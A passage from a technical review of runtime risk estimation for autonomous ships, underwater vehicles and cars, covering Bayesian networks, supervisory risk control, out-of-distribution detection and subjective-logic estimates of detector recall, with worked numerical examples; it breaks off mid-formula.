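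Engineers can also use generic failure data, which give the average failure rate for a type of component across many installations. These data are useful for machinery. If engines of a certain type stop unexpectedly once every 1,000 hours on average, the probability of a stop in the next hour is about 0.1%. But rates from crewed ships partly depend on onboard engineers who notice leaks or clean filters. On a ship without them, the same engine may fail more often and take longer to restart.

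### Tables that double with every cause

A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of parent states, and each needs its own conditional probability. An expert who spent one minute on each would need about 17 hours. In the ship network, "Prediction of obstacle intention" has six input nodes and two other functions as parents, which have 8,748 combinations with the states that Utne and colleagues suggest.

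A noisy-OR node avoids most of this work. For each cause i, the expert gives only the probability pᵢ that this cause alone would produce the effect. One more number, p₀, covers everything outside the model. The rest of the table follows from

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1-p_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-p_i).$$

Ten causes then require 11 numbers instead of 1,024. The formula assumes that each cause has an independent chance of producing the effect, so one cause doesn't make another more likely to produce it.

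In the earlier camera example, fog and a fault together made the camera miss 50% of obstacles. A noisy-OR node that matches the example's figures for normal conditions, fog alone and a fault alone gives only 36%, because it leaves out how fog and a fault worsen each other's effects. Engineers should therefore check dangerous combinations separately.

Another method, parent divorcing, puts intermediate nodes between the causes and the effect. If ten causes feed two intermediate nodes in groups of five, the tables need 32 + 32 + 4 = 68 numbers. The scenario nodes from STPA already do something similar. *Towards real-time safety monitoring for autonomous inland waterway vessels* (Louzis, Koimtzoglou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 model of remote pilotage combined both methods to shrink a network derived from STPA.

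Gezer and colleagues use ranked nodes, whose states are ordered from good to bad. An expert gives each parent a weight and chooses one number for the uncertainty, and a formula then generates the node's whole probability table. In the simplest form, the node's expected position on the scale is the weighted average of its parents' positions, so good conditions can cancel out a bad one. With ten equally weighted parents on a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), one at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 give an average of 0.18, which looks safe even if the one bad condition is a jammed rudder. A formula that gives extra weight to the worst parent would suit such cases better.

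### Weighing risk against operating cost

Johansen's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (2024), argues that existing ship control systems optimise efficiency and cost well but often cannot assess safety. The controller in Johansen and Utne's *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (2022) adds this assessment. They extended the STPA-based network to include the consequences of each hazard and the worst-case environmental conditions. The network's output becomes a "risk cost", which the controller weighs against operating costs when it chooses the active machinery, the control mode and the speed.

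In the case study, the controller chose the combination of these settings that scored best on its own cost function as conditions changed along a route, and it kept the ship under safe control. The result shows that the controller can make the trade-off, but it does not test whether the estimated risks were right.

The method matters most when a ship could lose power near land. *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2023) models this case in detail. A ship that loses propulsion runs aground if it drifts ashore before its engines restart. The model multiplies the probability of a grounding by its cost, and the software searches for the cheapest combination of route and machinery mode over a period such as the next hour.

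As an example with invented numbers, suppose a ship takes an hour to pass a stretch of coast while the wind blows towards land. With one engine running, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing propulsion during that hour. If it loses propulsion 1 km from the shore, it has a 20% chance of drifting aground before the engine restarts. At 3 km, that chance is 1%. With two engines running, the chance of losing propulsion is 1 in 20,000, and the chance that such a failure at 1 km ends in a grounding is 10%. A grounding costs €5 million.

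| Option | Probability of grounding | Expected loss | Extra fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engine, 1 km from shore | 1 in 5,000 | €1,000 | €0 | €1,000 |
| Two engines, 1 km from shore | 1 in 200,000 | €25 | €100 | €125 |
| One engine, 3 km from shore | 1 in 100,000 | €50 | €60 | €110 |

The cheapest choice is to sail further out on one engine. A controller that could change only the machinery could not have chosen this option, which is the 2023 work's main argument for deciding the route and machinery together. In its simulations, the paths were more efficient than those from earlier methods and closer to how a human navigator would steer near the shore.

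The cost assigned to a grounding determines how the ship should operate. Below about €320,000, it should stay near the coast on one engine, and above €8 million it should run both engines. Whoever sets this cost has to decide how much to include for an oil spill or for deaths, and may never see how the figure affects a particular voyage.

The sum uses only the product of probability and price, so a carefully chosen price is of little use if the network is badly calibrated. For example, if the network underestimates every probability by a factor of ten, the ship behaves as if a €5 million grounding cost €500,000.

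*Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation* (2023) uses the results of STPA directly, without a Bayesian network, to set the objective function and constraints of a controller that plans ahead. It tests the method on a simulated ship in coastal waters. Engineers do not have to fill in probability tables, but the weights in the objective function are harder to compare with evidence about accidents.

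### Comparison with a crewed ship

In *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023) added electronic navigational charts to the controller and compared its behaviour with data from a conventional crewed ship on two coastal routes. They found that its speed and manoeuvring were similar to the crew's.

The close match with the crew's choices is reassuring, because a controller with badly wrong risk estimates might have gone slowly in open water or fast through narrow passages. But a crew's choices also reflect the timetable and habit, so a close match does not prove that the estimated risks are accurate. Two routes are also unlikely to include the rare situations where a risk model would matter most.

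Johansen and colleagues also checked the controller against safety and performance requirements with a formal method based on temporal logic and Gaussian processes. Such methods score each simulated run by how far it exceeds or falls short of a requirement. If the ship must stay at least 50 m from shallow water, a run whose closest approach is 80 m scores +30, and one whose closest approach is 40 m scores −10. The Gaussian process helps choose the next simulation by predicting the scores for untested conditions, much as SYSAI did for the taxiing aircraft.

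The verification gives statistical confidence over a range of simulated conditions, which is weaker than a mathematical proof such as the one for R2U2's temporal algorithms. But it covers the whole control system's behaviour, including the Bayesian network's effect on the ship's speed. If both the requirement and the simulator leave out strong currents, however, the verification will not detect that the controller handles them badly.

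### Choosing a distance under the ice

In *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs*, Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to an underwater vehicle that maps the underside of sea ice. The vehicle follows the ice's contours by bouncing sound off it. Poor measurements make the distance to the ice less certain, and a collision could trap the vehicle.

Their Bayesian network estimates the current risk. They extended it to a decision network, which adds nodes for the available actions and for the value of the results. The vehicle chooses the action a that solves

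$$\max_a\ \mathrm{E}[\text{mission value} \mid a, \text{evidence}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{predicted risk}(a) \leq \text{limit}.$$

An earlier version, *Intelligent Risk-Based Under-Ice Altitude Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, balanced the reward of each distance from the ice against its risk. The two rules can lead to different choices, as these invented figures show:

| Distance from the ice | Value of data per km | Probability of loss per km, good measurements | Probability of loss per km, poor measurements |
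|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 m | 8 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 20 m | 4 | 0.02% | 0.08% |

With a risk limit of 0.1% per kilometre, the vehicle stays 10 m away when measurements are good and 20 m away when they are poor. If the engineers drop the limit and instead count a lost vehicle as a loss of 1,000 units of value, the best distances fall to 5 m and 10 m respectively.

A limit on risk is easier to explain than a penalty for it, but the limit has to cover the right period because risk accumulates. A vehicle with a 0.1% risk of loss per kilometre has a 9.5% risk over 100 km. *Results of Expert Judgments* describes a process in which the vehicle's owner first sets an acceptable probability of loss for the whole campaign, based on the costs of buying, operating and replacing the vehicle. If the owner accepts 5% over 100 km, the average risk has to stay near 0.05% per kilometre.

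When measurements are poor, none of the three distances is acceptable at that limit, so the vehicle needs a separate rule for choosing the least bad option. Turning back may not help much, because the way home is also under ice.

Bremnes and colleagues tested both the guidance and the decision network only in simulation. Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues (2023), a group at Aalto University in Finland, use a similar diagram for a different purpose, choosing safety measures. *Selecting cost-effective risk control option for advanced maritime operations* combines the diagram with STPA and a Bayesian network.

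### Estimating risk along a whole route

More recent NTNU work queries a Bayesian network at many points before the vessel commits to a path. Kaya, Gezer and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, use a planner that grows a tree of possible paths from the vessel's position. Each path's cost combines its length with the estimated probability of a collision or grounding. They ran 50 simulated trials for each of five settings:

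| Weight on distance | Extra length compared with the first row | Mean event probability | Highest event probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | – | 15% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Making the path 8% longer reduced the average probability of an accident by almost three-quarters, which looks worthwhile. But even at that setting, at least one of the 50 paths had a probability of 50%, which the average does not show. The zeros in the last row should not be taken literally, since every real route has some chance of an accident.

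Gezer and colleagues address the problem of rare bad paths with a limit. Their planner rejects any stretch of path on which the risk score rises above 0.15, however safe the rest is. For each type of event, the network gives the probabilities of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. These have weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so one catastrophic outcome counts as much as four critical ones. The score for an event is its average weight divided by 256, and the planner combines the scores for collision and grounding as

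$$r = 1 - (1 - r_{\text{collision}})(1 - r_{\text{grounding}}).$$

Two scores of 0.08 combine to 0.154, so a place with moderate danger from both shallow water and another ship can fail even though it would pass with either danger alone.

Gezer and colleagues did not calibrate the network to accident data and use its values only to compare places with one another. The limit of 0.15 therefore does not correspond to a 15% chance of a catastrophic collision. The values indicate which of two channels appears riskier, but a value of 0.10 does not show that a channel is safe enough.

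The network's coarse inputs are another weakness. It divides depths up to 200 m into five equal ranges, so 7 m and 39 m fall into the same one, though the difference matters greatly to a ship that needs 6 m of water. Separate inputs for the distance to shore and for whether the ship is heading towards shallow water partly compensate for this.

The test simulated a vessel modelled on NTNU's 36-metre research ship *Gunnerus* entering the harbour of Kristiansund. At 3 m/s, the ship covers one 50 m planning step in 16.7 seconds, and the planner must finish a new plan in that time. One risk calculation takes about 0.19 milliseconds, so there is time for roughly 88,000. Because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of points in the tree, the tree can have at most about 1,640 points. A network that took four times as long per calculation would halve that limit.

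The planner does not include the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, so it may pass another ship on the forbidden side if the estimated risk there is low. This is dangerous because the other ship's crew might turn the way the rules require and end up directly in the vessel's path. The simulation could not show this danger because the other ships kept their course and speed.

### Which risk, and how much of it

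A controller can also measure risk in different ways. In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) compared expected economic loss, the risk to an individual person and the probability of a hazardous event, using simulations and field trials with a surface vessel that followed an underwater vehicle in the Trondheimsfjord. The choice of measure influenced the planned path. This is to be expected, because a vessel may be equally likely to hit a rock or an occupied rowing boat, but hitting the boat could also injure the person in it.

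The usual risk limits for ships are hard to apply from minute to minute. Utne and colleagues cite guidelines from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, which propose a maximum fatality risk of 1 in 10,000 per year for crew on new ships. Spread evenly, this is about 1 in 88 million per hour. A ship could exceed that figure at every harbour entrance and still meet the annual limit because its hours at sea are much safer. A controller therefore needs a risk budget for the whole year or separate limits for each part of a voyage. Utne and colleagues regard converting the annual limit into a form a controller can use as an unsolved problem.

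Some vessels also have to use limited power to estimate their own risk. In *Dynamic risk analysis of maritime autonomous surface ships*, Kristensen, Liu and Utne study AutoNaut, a small research vessel that runs on wind and solar power. Using more sensors and taking readings more often gives it better information about its surroundings but drains the battery. The paper's dynamic Bayesian network models this trade-off over time and can identify the steps at which the mission is most likely to fail. When there is little wind or sun, it may be safer to switch a sensor off than to lose all power later.

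### SeaGuard and unlisted faults

A network built from STPA can only update the probabilities of scenarios that someone has already described. Louzis and colleagues at the National Technical University of Athens are developing SeaGuard, a tool meant to depend less on scenarios described in advance. It would first be used on a planned battery-powered container vessel for inland waterways, which would sail without a crew at least some of the time.

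SeaGuard would detect departures from normal operation and classify the cause as a fault or a cyber-attack. An attack that floods the ship's network may call for limiting traffic at the firewall, while a drifting sensor needs a replacement source of data. A model of the ship would then identify which functions the problem could disable, and a Bayesian network or similar model would estimate the likelihood of consequences such as a grounding. Finally, SeaGuard would recommend a response from a prepared library.

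Negative selection, a method inspired by the immune system, is one candidate for detecting faults. The software generates many random patterns, discards those that match data from normal operation and keeps the rest as detectors. The method needs no examples of past faults, which is useful for a new kind of ship. But unusual data don't always indicate danger, and Louzis and colleagues acknowledge that related methods can raise more false alarms than the alternatives.

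The detector for cyber-attacks would rely more on past examples. Louzis and colleagues plan to train part of it on KDD Cup 99 and a refined version of that dataset, which are benchmarks of simulated network traffic from the 1990s, not data from ships. The Bayesian network would still need a probability of grounding for each loss of function, and these probabilities are equally scarce for unforeseen and familiar faults. In 2025, SeaGuard was still a design, and its algorithms had not yet been developed or tested in simulation.

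## Object detectors: estimating failure rates in different conditions

Object detectors make errors often enough for engineers to count them, whereas accidents with autonomous ships are too rare. Each labelled person in a test image is a trial in which the detector either finds or misses the person. A monitor can use these results to estimate how often the detector misses people in the current weather and light. Engineers can put these estimates into a single Bayesian network with the other factors that affect risk, or keep a separate model for each component.

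### A network for valet parking

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies the first approach to a car that parks itself. After the driver leaves it at a drop-off area, the car plans and follows a path to a free space. While moving, it must not collide with a pedestrian. A neural network detects obstacles, and an emergency brake engages when the network reports one within a critical distance, so the brake does not engage if the network misses a pedestrian.

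The conditions in the Bayesian network come from a hazard analysis. The hazard is that the car fails to detect an object adequately. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance list the events that lead to it and follow from it, and attach operating conditions to each:

| Event | Conditions that affect it |
|---|---|
| An object is present | Open or closed car park, types of road user |
| The car detects it | Rain, fog, snow, lighting, angle of the sun, road curvature, speed |
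| The car brakes | Wet, snowy or gravel surface, speed |
| The car collides with it | Type of road user, speed |

They then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes through AND and OR gates. Each event in the tree becomes a node in the Bayesian network, each connection becomes an arrow, and each gate becomes a conditional probability table. If two independent causes have probabilities of 10% and 5%, the resulting event has a probability of 0.5% through an AND gate and 14.5% through an OR gate. Experts supply the first version of the tables, which engineers can refine with data from simulation or operation.

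Each condition also has to be divided into measurable bands. Fog has five, from visibility above 1,610 m to visibility below 60 m. Speed has only three, and the lowest covers everything below 31 km/h. A car parking itself will spend most of its time in that band, even though braking distance within it is 36 times as long at 30 km/h as at 5 km/h.

Software can adjust the limits by learning rules from simulated trips, but engineers need to check the rules. In the published example, two rules contradict each other on whether a car at 60 km/h in light rain is inside the operational design domain.

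### Adding the detector's own uncertainty

The network combines these conditions with three kinds of evidence about the detector. The first is how well its training data cover the relevant scenarios, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure as the fraction of examples that are relevant. This is a weak measure, because a training set of a thousand pictures of the same foggy car park would score 100%.

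The second is the uncertainty in the neural network's output, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout. The computer analyses the same image several times, each time with a different random selection of the network's units switched off. If the score for a pedestrian stays near 0.9, the output is stable, but if it varies between 0.3 and 0.9, the output is less trustworthy. This method would not reveal errors that the network makes consistently.

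The third is how well the detector did in tests, measured by the distance between its output and the correct answer.

While the car is moving, the current weather, lighting, road type and speed enter the network as observations. Inference then gives a probability for each state of the node that represents the detector's performance. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance intend to derive an expected performance and a variance from these probabilities, but they give no formula for the variance. One way to calculate it is to assign a detection rate to each state, as in this example with invented numbers:

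| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of good performance (finds 95% of pedestrians) | 80% | 10% |
| Probability of reduced performance (finds 80%) | 15% | 40% |
| Probability of poor performance (finds 50%) | 5% | 50% |
| Expected detection rate | 90.5% | 66.5% |
| Variance | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| Standard deviation | 11 points | 17 points |

The variance is useful here because it distinguishes a detector that certainly finds 80% of pedestrians from one that may find 95% or 50%. It would add nothing with a yes-or-no node, because the probability of correct behaviour, p, already determines the variance, which is always p(1 − p).

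The only result is a demonstration in the CARLA simulator. A script changed the weather during the drive, and the network updated a confidence value based on the weather, road type and speed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance did not compare this value with how often the detector missed a pedestrian. The value would also be hard to interpret, because a low value could mean that the detector is poor in fog or only that nobody has tested it in those conditions.

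### Sign recognition in a platoon

Arshadizadeh and colleagues represent the failure of a learned component more directly in a runtime Bayesian network. In their simulated platoon, a neural network reads speed-limit signs, and an out-of-distribution detector called SafeML checks each image. The detector's result is a node in the Bayesian network, alongside speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and sensor quality.

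SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images for the sign that the recogniser reports. It has to use the reported sign because the true one is unknown during driving. For each of the three colour channels, it measures the difference between the two sets of values and estimates the probability that a difference at least as large would arise by chance. According to the published formula, SafeML flags the image if this probability is 1% or less in any channel.

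The network gave the following results when the distance and the sensors were satisfactory:

| SafeML flag | Speed compared with the recognised limit | Most probable state | Probability of the fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | within it | Fully safe, 42% | 4% |
| no | above it | Elevated risk, 32% | 4% |
| yes | within it | Fallback, 54% | 54% |
| yes | above it | Fallback, 42% | 42% |

If the recogniser mistakes a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h one, a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h appears to obey the limit. The flag makes the vehicle change to a simpler form of cruise control even though its speed and distance look normal.

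The recogniser had correctly classified two of the eight images that SafeML flagged in the published results. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider such false alarms harmless because the fallback is safe. But they concentrated on misread signs, so the results do not show how often ordinary signs would trigger the flag. A single image usually has a narrower range of brightness than a collection of images, which could make SafeML flag many ordinary signs. A platoon that kept switching to the fallback would lose most of its fuel savings.

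The flag also does not record how unfamiliar an image is, so an image just over the threshold and a completely black one lead to the same 54%. A node with several levels of unfamiliarity would allow a milder response to the first image, but engineers would need to know how often the recogniser fails at each level.

### From yes-or-no guarantees to probabilities

The platoon network builds on *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* by Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues. They wanted to add probabilities to conditional safety certificates, which use only yes-or-no conditions. These certificates are the same kind of approved rules that Fraunhofer used for warehouse robots, but in a platoon each vehicle's guarantees also depend on what the other vehicles can guarantee.

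Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, describe certificates for two lorries. A person drives the leader, and software controls the speed of the follower. The follower needs to know the leader's speed to calculate a safe gap, and the leader can measure its own speed better than the follower can. Each manufacturer can have its lorry's certificate approved in advance without knowing which other lorry it will meet. On the road, the lorries match what one needs with what the other can guarantee:

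| Leader's condition | Leader's guarantee | Follower's response |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel-speed sensors and engine-based speed calculation both work | Speed error of at most 2 km/h | Follows at a short distance |
| Only the engine-based calculation works | Speed error of at most 4 km/h | Follows at a medium distance |
| Neither works | None | Ends the platoon |

The follower must also measure its own speed correctly, and the short gap requires a communication delay below 300 milliseconds. The follower is ultimately responsible for safety because it can still increase the gap if the radio link fails.

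A rough calculation shows how much the guarantees affect the gap between the lorries. Suppose both travel at 80 km/h and the leader can brake at 6 m/s². If the leader's reported speed may be 2 km/h too high, it may stop in 2 m less than the follower calculates, so the gap must be 2 m longer. A possible error of 4 km/h adds 4 m. A delay of 300 milliseconds adds almost 7 m, so a better radio link could shorten the gap more than a better speed sensor.

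Yes-or-no conditions work well for a sensor that has either failed or not, but are less suitable when the vehicle is unsure whether a condition holds. In one example by Kabir and colleagues, uncertain inputs lead to a 53% probability that the follower is safe and within the speed limit, and a 26% probability that it cannot verify one or both of these. They choose the action for the most probable state, so the vehicle carries on as normal. This is a poor rule when the states differ in severity. Briefly increasing the gap does little harm, and the 26% probability may well justify it.

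### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and colleagues, at Fraunhofer IKS, keep the contract but make its guarantee a probability. Their framework, CUBICS, gives each learned component its own contract instead of putting all components into one network. Each contract contains assumptions about the present conditions and a guarantee for each combination of conditions. The assumptions and guarantees are expressed as opinions in subjective logic.

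An opinion on a yes-or-no question divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If a detector has found r people and missed s, the opinion that it will find a person is

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

W is the weight of the prior, which Herd and colleagues set to 2. The expected probability is b + au, where the base rate a is the probability expected without evidence. With no observations, the uncertainty u is 1 and the expected probability equals the base rate. As observations accumulate, the uncertainty falls and the base rate matters less.

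Every such opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over all possible detection rates from 0 to 1. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives its two parameters as

$$\alpha=r+aW, \qquad \beta=s+(1-a)W.$$

With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the expected probability is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Hartsell and colleagues used for the simulated car. Subjective logic therefore gives the same estimate, but adds a measure of how much evidence supports it and rules for combining opinions. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to confidence in a whole safety argument during operation.

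The uncertainty u depends only on the number of observations, so a detector that found 11 of 22 people has the same u as one that found 5 of 22. Engineers need the beta distribution to know how far the true rate might be from the estimate.

### Fog at dawn or dusk

CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions. Two types of weather and two times of day give four situations, and adding a yes-or-no condition would double that to eight. Herd and colleagues assume that the detector has a roughly constant failure rate within each situation.

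They tested this on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 labelled driving images, with a widely used type of detector called YOLOv12. They measured its recall, the share of labelled people it found in the 10,000 validation images. The last column, calculated from the beta distributions, gives the range that contains the true recall with 95% probability.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | 95% range |
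|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.0005 | 0.650 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.578 | 0.416 | 0.005 | 0.581 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.208 | 0.708 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.10–0.44 |
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.0001 | 0.653 | 0.65–0.66 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the total weight is 5 + 17 + 2 = 24. The belief is 5/24, the disbelief 17/24 and the uncertainty 2/24. The expected recall is 0.208 + 0.5 × 0.083 = 0.25.

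This barely affects the pooled recall of 0.653 because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. Even if the detector had missed all 22, the pooled recall would still round to 0.653. If a car used the pooled figure in fog, its estimated detection rate would be about two people in three, when the data suggest one in four.

If the 22 observations in this case are independent, Herd and colleagues' data give a 99.5% probability that the true recall is below one half. More data would narrow the range, but the company already has good reason to slow the car down or keep it out of such fog. Herd and colleagues instead put this case among those where the recall seems adequate but the uncertainty is high, which would call for more testing before use.

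CUBICS gives more cautious estimates than simple division when there is almost no data. The images contained just one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Simple division gives a recall of 0%, while CUBICS gives an expected recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. One truck is too little evidence to estimate recall reliably, and the high uncertainty value makes this clear.

### When the situation itself is uncertain

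When it is uncertain whether a car is in fog, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. Suppose the probability is 80% for fog at dawn and 20% for a clear day, and the detector misses a person. CUBICS counts 0.8 of a miss for fog at dawn and 0.2 for a clear day. The expected recall for fog at dawn falls from 6/24 (25%) to 6/24.8 (24.2%), and the estimate for clear days hardly changes.

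This fractional update is simple but ignores what a miss implies about the weather. The probability of a miss is about 75% in fog and 35% on a clear day, so by Bayes' rule a miss raises the probability of fog from 80% to 0.8 × 0.75/(0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35), or about 90%. The fractional update still uses 80%, so the estimates for easily confused situations gradually move towards each other. If every image had an 80% chance of showing fog, the estimated detection rate in fog would settle at about 33% instead of 25%.

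Neither main experiment tests this update. In a simulation of 5,000 cycles, CUBICS recovered the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had assigned to eight situations, but the software was given the true situation each time. The tests with road images used the weather labels in the data.

Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving up to half of the clear-day observations into either snowy nights, which already had a lot of data, or fog at dawn. The estimates for both conditions became too optimistic, and even a small amount of mislabelled evidence visibly changed the fog estimate. They conclude that such errors mostly make CUBICS resemble a pooled estimate and do not lead to overconfidence.

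Their formula for uncertainty contradicts the second part of this conclusion. Moving 1% of the clear-day observations to fog adds about 42 people to the 22 already there. The expected recall rises from 0.25 to 0.51 while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate is wrong but appears better supported. A weather classifier with 99% accuracy on clear days would be enough to cause this, so the labels for rare situations need checking before anyone relies on the estimates.

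### Combining the situations

Engineers also need an overall figure for the safety case. CUBICS combines the opinions, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For people, the expected recall is again 0.653, but the uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the pooled figure of 0.000081. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the combined uncertainty is between 15 and 25 times the pooled figure.

Herd and colleagues think the larger figure better reflects what is known, because it includes the uncertainty in rare situations. But the ratio depends heavily on how finely they divide the data. Each situation has its own prior weight of 2, so in a simple weighted average, k situations give about k times the pooled uncertainty, even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The 21-fold difference therefore does not mean that the pooled estimate was 21 times too confident.

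The more practical advantage is that engineers can change the weights to suit new conditions, such as a move to a foggier city, which a pooled estimate does not allow. If a tenth of the people a car meets are in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall falls from 65% to about 61%.

Defining situations more finely describes the conditions better but leaves less data for each situation. Ten conditions with three values each would make 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test images. Most would contain no people, so their estimates would equal the base rate. Herd and colleagues suggest a hierarchy, in which related situations could share evidence.

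Another problem is that CUBICS never discounts old observations. If a software update reduced the clear-day recall from 65% to 50%, the estimate would still be 62% after another 1,000 people.

### From a missed person to a collision

CUBICS estimates the likelihood of a detection failure, not of a mishap. A detector with a recall of 65% misses 35% of people, but the car will not necessarily hit them. Many may be far away or on the pavement, and radar or a later image may reveal them in time. CUBICS counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone directly in front of the car.

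A detector's failure rate can have little effect on safety. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates cars that can fail to detect a hazard or fail to respond properly to one they have detected. With the chosen parameters, detection failures were rare and the number of accidents depended largely on how often cars responded wrongly to hazards they had correctly detected, so a better detector would have done little for safety in that model.

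Several misses in a row matter more than a single miss. If misses were independent, a detector with a recall of 65% would miss the same person in ten images in a row about 3 times in 100,000. But someone in dark clothing at night is hard to see in every image. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in this way, but their calculation treats each person as a separate trial.

Clustering also makes the estimates less certain than they appear. If the 22 people in fog came from only four images, and the detector found everyone in one image and nobody in the other three, the evidence would amount to closer to four observations than 22. The 95% range for the recall would then be about 5% to 72%.

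The counts also depend on labels, which come with the test images but not with the live data used in shadow mode, where the detector runs without affecting the car. If lidar supplies the labels and fog affects it too, the count omits people whom both the detector and the lidar miss, so the estimated recall in fog is too high.

### One network or many component models

A network for an entire vehicle would be difficult to maintain, and Herd and colleagues point out that current safety cases do not require one. These cases usually combine numbers for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest. When the maker updates the camera software, it can revise one contract without changing the others. In principle, the detector's guarantee can also become an assumption in the planner's contract, but Herd and colleagues tested only one component and left combining components for later work.

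A combination must account for causes that several components share. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens its stopping distance. Separate averages would hide this link, as they did for the two barriers in the bow-tie diagram. Radar and lidar can also fail together, since both sometimes have trouble separating a stationary object from the background.

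*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a Bayesian network for two redundant sensors. Dense traffic affects the second sensor directly and the first by hiding objects from view. The fault tree treats these conditions as independent, while the network has arrows from traffic density to both. In the paper's invented data, the combined system misses an object 9.6 times as often in dense traffic as in light traffic.

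However, almost all of that increase comes through the second sensor. According to the probability tables, both sensors miss the same object 1.93 times in 10,000. Multiplying their average miss rates gives 1.83 in 10,000, so ignoring the shared cause produces an error of only about 5%. A whole-system network is worth building when a shared cause strongly affects several components, but engineers may need a rough version to find out whether it does.

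A network with arrows from causes to effects can also predict what a change would do. In another example by Gansch and colleagues, the detector misses 4.8% of objects in bright images and 5.3% in images of medium brightness, but the bright images come mostly from sunny days, when detection is easier anyway. If the weather stayed the same, the detector would miss 5.9% of objects with every image bright and 5.1% with every image at medium brightness. An engineer who had a table for brightness alone might mistakenly brighten every image. CUBICS could avoid this mistake if its situations included both weather and brightness.

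The *Safety integrity framework* traces the effects through to injury. In its main example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The following car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (radar, lidar and camera) detect the stopped vehicle. The network links the following car's speed and the stopped vehicle's position to each sensor's detection distance, and then to the speed of any collision and the probability of injury.

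In an illustrative calculation with 100,000 simulated encounters, the injury rate was about one per million hours of driving, roughly ten times the total the designers allowed. The main reason was speed, because a faster car detected the obstacle later and needed more room to stop. The remedy was to limit how much faster the car could travel than traffic in the next lane, a solution that a miss rate for each sensor would not have revealed.

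Errors can also spread through a large network. The same example applies Laplace's rule to sensors that missed the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials. The correct estimates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, but the published ones are ten times lower. If the sensors fail independently, this mistake makes the estimated chance of two failing together a hundred times too low.

The framework limits the size of its networks by building one for each hazardous scenario and reusing parts between them. This partly answers the objection from Herd and colleagues, because nobody has to model the entire vehicle in every situation. The networks are for validation before release, so they would need live inputs and faster calculations to work as runtime monitors.

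The two approaches can also work together. Engineers could use the recall that CUBICS estimates for fog at dawn to fill in a Bayesian network's table for missed obstacles. If the situations include every important shared cause of failure, engineers can multiply the components' failure probabilities within each situation and then average the results across situations. They need a larger network when a shared cause is hidden, such as dirt on several sensors.

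## Testing whether a risk estimate is right

CUBICS can count a detector's errors on labelled images. A single trip can't show whether an estimated mishap probability is right, so engineers have to compare many estimates with what happened.

### Ranking and calibration

A risk model should rank dangerous moments above safe ones, and its probabilities should match how often mishaps follow. If a well-calibrated monitor rates 1,000 situations at 2%, about 20 of them should end in a mishap. The count will usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance, so 25 mishaps would be little evidence against the monitor, while 35 would be good evidence that it underestimates the risk in such situations.

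Halving every probability from a calibrated model leaves the ranking of situations unchanged but makes the risk estimates too low. A monitor with a 1% limit would then allow situations with a true risk of nearly 2%.

Some researchers give up on calibration and learn only the ranking. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, argue that recordings of everyday driving contain too few crashes to supply a numerical risk for each moment. But the recordings do show that some moments are more dangerous than others, such as the last second before a crash compared with several seconds earlier. Their model gives each moment a score R and learns from such pairs with the formula

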